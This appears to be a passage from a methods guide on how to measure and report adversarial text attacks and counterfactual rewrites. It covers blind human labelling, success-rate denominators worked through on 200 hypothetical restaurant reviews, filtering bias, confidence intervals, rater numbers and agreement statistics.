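4. Fix the allowed edits and thresholds before the search, using ratings of separate texts. Morris and colleagues also ask researchers not to introduce a new search method and new constraints together, since nobody can then tell which of them raised the success rate. Warning signs include unexplained thresholds and thresholds that differ between the methods under comparison. Results at one stricter and one looser setting show how much depends on the choice.

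5. Have people label the rewrites without seeing the predictions. A rater who knows that the classifier answered "positive" may start looking for praise in the soup review. To find out whether this has happened, a second group can label some of the same texts blind. The raters should also label unaltered texts, as a baseline, and rewrites that failed to change the prediction, since some of these may be obstinate errors.

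6. Report all four outcomes and the discarded rewrites. A flip rate alone doesn't separate the model's errors from its correct responses to a changed text. When a paper omits some outcomes, its counts usually don't add up to the number of texts it started with.

### What the raters see

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, each participant first labelled five rewrites shuffled with five unaltered texts, and never saw two versions of the same text in this part. The questionnaire used the term "computer-altered" instead of "adversarial examples" and contained no hints about how the program chose its replacements. Participants recruited through a crowdsourcing platform also had to pass two attention checks.

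Annotators can be blinded to more than the model's prediction. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that score the steps of mathematical reasoning, had three experts check 500 rewritten solutions without seeing the scores or the type of attack. The experts judged the final answer and the reasoning separately, which matters because a rewrite can preserve one and damage the other. For attacks that pad a solution with extra steps, 99.2% of the rewrites kept the answer and 96.4% kept the reasoning valid.

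*Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026), a study of language models that review scientific papers, includes a good way to detect careless raters. People compared abstracts with rewritten versions and judged whether the research content was the same. Two of the pairs were controls, one with identical texts and one with a reported result reversed. Someone who sees a difference in the identical pair or misses the reversal is probably not reading carefully. After unreliable responses were removed, 88.9% of the rest judged the rewrites equivalent. But the study checked only one abstract for each of six rewriting strategies, so the variation in acceptance rates, from 81% to 100%, may come from the abstracts as much as from the strategies.

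Raters also need a way to say that a rewrite is broken or unclear. The form in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of models that evaluate images and text, includes "Incorrect Perturbation" and "Not Sure" among its five options. The study's raters also read a description of the intended change, which is useful for checking whether a program made the right edit. People labelling sentiment shouldn't see such a description, because it reveals the answer the researchers expect.

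Written instructions should define the task, use neutral wording and cover edge cases, according to *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024). For restaurant reviews, they should include a rule for mixed opinions, such as a review that praises the waiter but complains about cold soup. A pilot helps find cases the instructions miss. In *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, all three raters evaluated 50 samples, the group discussed its disagreements, and the researchers then revised the guidelines.

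### An attack on 200 reviews

Suppose a sentiment classifier with two labels correctly classifies 200 restaurant reviews. An attack finds rewrites that change the prediction for 160 of them, so its reported success rate is 80%. Raters then label the 160 rewrites.

| Outcome | Reviews | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed, true label the same | 96 | 48% |
| Prediction changed, true label changed too | 40 | 20% |
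| Prediction changed, raters agreed on no label | 24 | 12% |
| Attack found no rewrite that changed the prediction | 40 | 20% |

Only the 96 rewrites in the top row are adversarial examples, so the success rate is 48%. In the 40 rewrites in the second row, the meaning changed and the classifier correctly changed its prediction, so a defence that prevented those changes in prediction would make the classifier less accurate.

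The success rate is 48% (96/200) if the 24 ambiguous rewrites count as failures, 60% (120/200) if they count as successes, and 55% (96/176) if they are excluded. The best headline figure is 48%, because an attack should count as a success only if it shows that the model is wrong. The 24 still belong in a separate row, so that readers can apply another rule.

Of the 160 reported successes, 96 hold up, which is also 60%. This figure describes how far to trust the attack's output, not how often the attack works, so a paper has to give the denominator with each percentage.

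The voting rule affects how many texts count as ambiguous. If five raters choose between two labels and a simple majority decides, every text gets a label and the ambiguous row disappears. The raters might still have split three to two on the same 24 texts, which is weak evidence for either label. Requiring four votes out of five, or offering an "unclear" option, keeps such cases visible.

Rewrites with ambiguous labels can outnumber those that clearly reverse the label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) reports preserved, reversed and ambiguous labels separately for claims rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. Among the 15 techniques it kept, 90.2% of the rewrites preserved the label and fewer than 1.5% reversed it, so most of the rest were ambiguous.

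### A counterfactual generator on 200 reviews

Now suppose a counterfactual generator rewrites the same 200 reviews, and raters label all the results, including those that didn't change the prediction.

| | Prediction stays | Prediction changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label stays | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| True label changes | 35 | 120 | 155 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

If any rewrite that changes the prediction counts as a success, the generator succeeds on 150 of 200 rewrites, or 75%. If the true label must change too, it succeeds on 120, or 60%. For explaining this classifier, 75% is the right figure, because the 30 rewrites that changed only the prediction show real weaknesses in the classifier. For someone who only wants training data, the prediction doesn't matter, and the right figure is the 155 rewrites with a new true label, or 77.5%.

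The table also shows that the classifier missed 35 (23%) of the 155 rewrites whose true label changed. Neither the 75% nor the 60% reveals these obstinate errors, and raters would not have found them if they had labelled only the 150 flips.

The same 35 rewrites lower the generator's flip rate. Of the 50 rewrites that did not flip the classifier's label, the generator failed to change the review's sentiment in 15 and succeeded in the other 35. All 50 are useless as counterfactual explanations. A better generator might help with the 15, but the 35 are evidence of a fault in the classifier.

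The 30 rewrites in the top right are errors in the other direction. They make up two-thirds of the 45 rewrites that kept their true label, but that share isn't the classifier's error rate on harmless edits in general. If the generator searched for rewrites that change the prediction, it will have produced these errors far more often than ordinary editing would.

### Filtered and unfiltered outputs

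Many programs discard bad rewrites before anyone sees them. This is sensible when a user wants one good explanation, but it distorts comparisons. If the generator above discards the 50 rewrites that failed to change the prediction, its flip rate rises from 75% to 100%, even though neither the generator nor the classifier has improved. The share of rewrites with a changed true label rises from 77.5% to 80%, and the classifier's 35 misses disappear from the data.

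Wang and colleagues warn of the same bias in fluency scores in their survey. Methods that use GPT-2 to remove ungrammatical sentences often score better on fluency than methods without such a filter. If fluency is also measured by GPT-2's perplexity, the filter has already selected sentences that score well. Some programs likewise keep only the rewrites that a strong classifier assigns to the desired label, so validity measured with the same classifier will be perfect.

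A fair comparison applies the same filter to every method, reports results before and after filtering, and keeps the original number of texts as the denominator, so that a text with no surviving rewrite counts as a failure. Kalyvas and colleagues, for example, divide the number of changed predictions by the number of texts rather than by the number of rewrites that passed a check.

A study can justifiably filter out rewrites that change the label, since invalid rewrites don't belong in a robustness test, but it still has to report how many it removed. *EST-PRM* reports that 4,687 of its 5,000 rewritten solutions remained, so 313 were removed. If most of the removed rewrites came from one kind of attack, the results describe an easier version of that attack.

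Selecting whole rewriting methods can also make the result look better than it is. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* tests each technique on 30 claims and drops those that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. A measured rate of 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 92%, so chance probably decided some of the borderline cases. The 90.2% preservation rate for the remaining techniques may be slightly too high, because it comes from the same claims used to select them. Measuring the rate on a new sample of claims would avoid this.

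### How many texts

The attack's 48% success rate is an estimate from 200 reviews, and another 200 would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual textbook approximation for samples smaller than a few hundred and describes alternatives, including the Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval contains every possible true rate that a statistical test would not reject, given the observed count. For 96 successes out of 200, it runs from about 41% to 55%. For 24 out of 50, also 48%, it would run from about 34% to 63%.

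To plan a study, researchers can turn the calculation around. If m is the margin of error they will accept and p the rate they expect, the approximate number of texts is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.5, the most cautious assumption, a margin of five percentage points requires 384 texts and a margin of ten requires 96. Comparisons need more texts. If two attacks each succeed on about half of a separate set of 200 texts, the margin on the difference between their success rates is about ten points. Running both attacks on the same texts usually makes the comparison more precise.

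A sample sized to give a certain margin of error for a whole dataset gives a wider margin for each rewriting method within it. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) checked 381 of its 38,692 rewritten programming tasks by hand, the number required for a margin of five percentage points. The rewrites came from 34 methods, so an average of only 11 were checked per method. Even if all 11 rewrites by one method had kept their meaning, up to about 24% of that method's output could still have changed the meaning. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about each method have to choose a sample size for each one.

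A count of zero also needs an interval. If raters find no changed labels among 50 rewrites, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (3 divided by the number of rewrites).

Human evaluations in language processing have often been too small for precise estimates. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 117 rating-scale comparisons between systems, drawn from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. Most of the experiments covered no more than 100 items. For 34% of the experiments, the paper didn't give the number of ratings per item.

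### How many raters

Published advice conflicts on how to spend a fixed budget for raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends one rating per item, so that the money covers as many different items as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that fewer items with more ratings each, sometimes as many as 100, can make a comparison of two models more reproducible. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic language.

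Part of the conflict comes from different goals. Someone ranking systems by average quality can let the quirks of individual raters cancel out over many texts. A perturbation study has to sort individual rewrites into valid, invalid and ambiguous, and a single rating can't show that a text is ambiguous. *Beyond Naturalness* calls three raters the practical minimum for a stable estimate of agreement. Five are better for assigning labels, because they allow a four-out-of-five rule. Five raters for each of 200 rewrites and 50 unaltered reviews would give 1,250 labels. Dozens of raters per text are worthwhile mainly when the study is about the distribution of opinion, as with offensive language.

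A report should also include a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. For two raters, the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026), two students judged whether each rewrite had raised, lowered or left unchanged an intended property, such as the reliability of a source, or was irrelevant. They agreed on 75% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.57, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42%. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement and works with any number of raters. The experts in *EST-PRM* reached an alpha of 0.82.

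Kappa can be low even when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two raters each say that 95% of rewrites kept their label, and they agree on 92% of the rewrites. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.16. The raters mostly agree about the intact rewrites but not about which few are faulty. The report should therefore give percentage agreement as well as kappa.

### What published guidance asks for

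*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) includes a checklist for human evaluation. It covers the exact questions and answer options, the platform, the number of participants and the qualifications they needed, an estimate of the effect size with a power analysis, significance tests and an agreement analysis. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a standard form for recording such details, to be completed once for each experiment.

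Many papers still leave out important details about their human annotation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90% of the tasks and the number of items for 86%. But they reported on rater training for only 19% and language proficiency for 24%, and they released the instructions for 34%. These rates are approximate, since the model matched the human reference labels only about 80% of the time. They may also be too high, because the search selected papers that mention human annotation in their title or abstract.

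Studies that used people to evaluate a model's output reported fewer details than studies that used them to build a dataset. Perturbation studies often belong to the first group, and their main claim may depend on the raters. A major checklist introduced in 2022 produced no clear increase in reporting, so a checklist alone may not be enough. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also want comparable details when a language model replaces the raters, including its exact version, the prompt, the sampling settings and how the researchers validated it.

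General guidance doesn't cover the edits themselves, so a perturbation study should also publish its thresholds, the number of attempts allowed per text, the four outcomes and every rewrite, including the discarded ones. Other researchers can then apply a different definition without repeating the experiment.

### A checklist for judging a claim

- Does the paper identify the model whose predictions changed, and was that model right about the original texts?
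- Do the conditions for success cover the true label, or does any flip count?
- Did the researchers fix the allowed edits and thresholds before the search, and do the methods under comparison share them?
- Did people who couldn't see the predictions label the rewrites, and did they label unaltered texts too?
- Do the outcomes, including ambiguous and discarded rewrites, add up to the number of texts at the start?
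- Did raters also see the rewrites that left the prediction unchanged? If not, the study can't rule out obstinate errors.
- Is the claimed difference larger than the margin of error for the number of texts behind it?
- Can you read the rewrites yourself? If so, label 20 of the reported successes before looking at the predictions.
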